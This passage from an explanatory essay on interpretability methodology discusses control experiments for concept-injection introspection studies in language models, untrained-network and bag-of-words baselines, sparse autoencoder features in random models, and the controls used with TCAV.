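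### Other concepts and other questions

Comparing a concept vector with a random direction doesn't show whether an effect depends on the particular concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by injecting one of nine concepts and asking the model to choose it from a list. They read the answer probabilities from a layer near the end of the network, where the signal was clearest. The right-hand column below is derived from the averages they report.

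| Concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Probability when another concept was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model was right most often on "programming", but it also chose "programming" more than a third of the time when the researchers injected something else (right-hand column). It was right less often on "love", but chose it wrongly far less often. Over all nine concepts, the average probability of the correct answer was about 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. "Programming" and "truth" account for nearly three quarters of the total across the nine concepts.

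Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise these choices by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer reveals about the injected concept. It was 1.05 bits with this prompt and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts, out of a possible 3.17. They argue that this rules out generic noise, but mutual information doesn't require correct answers. A model that always answered "cats" for bread and "bread" for cats would score the same on those two concepts as a model that was always right. Nine fixed random vectors might also produce mutual information if each favoured a different answer. The table is better evidence than mutual information that the model identifies some concepts. Testing nine random vectors with the same lengths as the concept vectors would provide a baseline for the mutual information.

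Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses, and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific but wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent.

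Lederman and Mahowald found no resemblance between the models' wrong answers and the injected concepts. Some resemblance would be expected if the reports depended on the vector's content. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is, which fits Lindsey's results with negated vectors. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent respectively.

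Researchers can also inject the same vector while asking a different question, to check whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* found this bias in its own experiments. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is normally "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts below 0.2 percentage points for questions with an obvious answer.

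Obvious questions are weak controls, though, because when a model is almost certain of its answer, even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. In one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' conditions, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 82. The same change in the odds would raise a probability of 0.001 per cent to only 0.08 per cent. Answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

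Lederman and Mahowald chose questions closer to the original question. At one layer and strength where Qwen often reported an injection, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent trials, it also agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In the layers they selected for later experiments, these rates stayed below the rate for the original question. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say a different model had received an injection as to say it had received one itself, so the results there provide no evidence that it detects its own injections.

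### Untrained networks

McGrath and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline for their chess probes, because if a probe also works with random weights, training can't fully explain its success. Rubin and colleagues also used an untrained network, OLMo 3 32B before its first training step, and found an accuracy of 37.2 per cent for the altered sentence. The probe reached 99.1 per cent in the finished base model, so the untrained network already had about 30 per cent of the finished model's advantage over guessing.

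Each layer of a language model combines information from earlier tokens, even with random weights, so a strong disturbance in one sentence leaves traces in the tokens that follow. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three randomly initialised networks, using random directions and no question in the prompt. After 256 further tokens, a probe could locate the altered sentence 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when they had altered nothing.

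After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The finished base model answered correctly in 89.6 per cent of trials. A probe can thus recover information that the model doesn't yet use in its answers. Similarly, an accurate TCAV classifier doesn't show that a class logit depends on the concept.

Rubin and colleagues pooled concept vectors and random directions in these trials, so the results don't show whether meaningful vectors are easier to locate. They also ran the no-question experiment on a trained network, but the probe scored unexpectedly high even when they had altered nothing. They couldn't explain this and drew no conclusions from the comparison. Without the unaltered runs as a control, they might have reported the high accuracy as an effect of training.

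A partly trained network can narrow down which stage of training matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42.3 per cent of trials without. Only the version with further training distinguished the two kinds of trial. An untrained network couldn't have shown this because it can't answer questions.

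To check whether the input alone reveals the answer, researchers can use a simpler baseline than an untrained network. Hazenoot and colleagues compared probes on four language models with a classifier whose only input is which words and word pairs a sentence contains. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each topic.

| Topic | Words and word pairs | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 88.3% | 95.1% |
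| Social | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| Governance | 85.6% | 86.3% |

For governance, the difference of 0.7 points is well within the margin of error, so the probe's accuracy of 86 per cent gives almost no evidence that the language model represents governance beyond the words themselves.

### Directions learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from activations without concept labels. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then describe what the texts that most activate each direction have in common. Random controls are especially important here because people and language models can find a description for almost any set of texts.

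Heap, Lawson and colleagues used language models with random weights as a control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on random and trained models, then used an automated procedure to score how well descriptions of the autoencoders' features fitted. The scores were similar for both kinds of model.

One possible reply is that the directions in a random model are interpretable but simple. A random network still gives each token its own activations, so a direction may respond to a single word, such as "river", and a description naming that word would be accurate. If so, the result weakens the score as evidence of what a model has learned, but doesn't show that the directions in trained models are equally simple. A researcher defending a particular direction would have to show that it captures something the directions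 from a random model don't, or that it affects the trained model's output.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes the second route with transcoders, a related tool that learns directions from what a layer computes. The researchers selected the 200 learned features that pushed the model most strongly toward answering "no". Resetting these features to the values they have without an injection reduced reports of an injection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Resetting the 200 features that pushed most strongly toward "yes" made no meaningful difference, so the effect doesn't come from resetting just any 200 influential features. These comparison features weren't random, however, and a set matched to the "no" features for how much they changed under injection would be a closer control.

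The comparison with the base model is weaker. The most important "no" feature responded to injection much less clearly in the base model, which the paper attributes to the missing training. But the transcoder learned its features from the finished assistant model, so they may fit the base model less well.

### Which controls TCAV includes

Standard TCAV practice includes a form of random labels, the vectors learned from pairs of random picture sets. These vectors provide a comparison for scores but don't measure how easily the classifier memorises. Analysts check for memorisation by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures, which is adequate as long as none of them are near-duplicates of the training pictures.

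The standard method doesn't use random directions of equal length as controls, although its definition scales every vector to length one. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* tested them and found more false positives than with shuffled labels.

TCAV only partly tests concepts against unrelated ones. Relative TCAV compares a concept with others, but the analyst usually picks plausible alternatives to rank. To test specificity, an analyst would also score concepts that should be unrelated to the class, such as musical instruments for "zebra", and report how many pass the same significance test as "striped".

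Standard practice doesn't include untrained networks as a control. An analyst could learn the "striped" vector in, say, 20 copies of the network with different random weights and compare the classifiers' accuracy on held-out pictures with the accuracy in the trained network. If the accuracy is about the same, the layer can separate the pictures without training. The copies' TCAV scores have to be interpreted differently, because the logits of an untrained network don't correspond to any class. If the final layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative and no sensitivity is zero, the scores average 0.5, and their spread shows how extreme a score the architecture can produce by chance.
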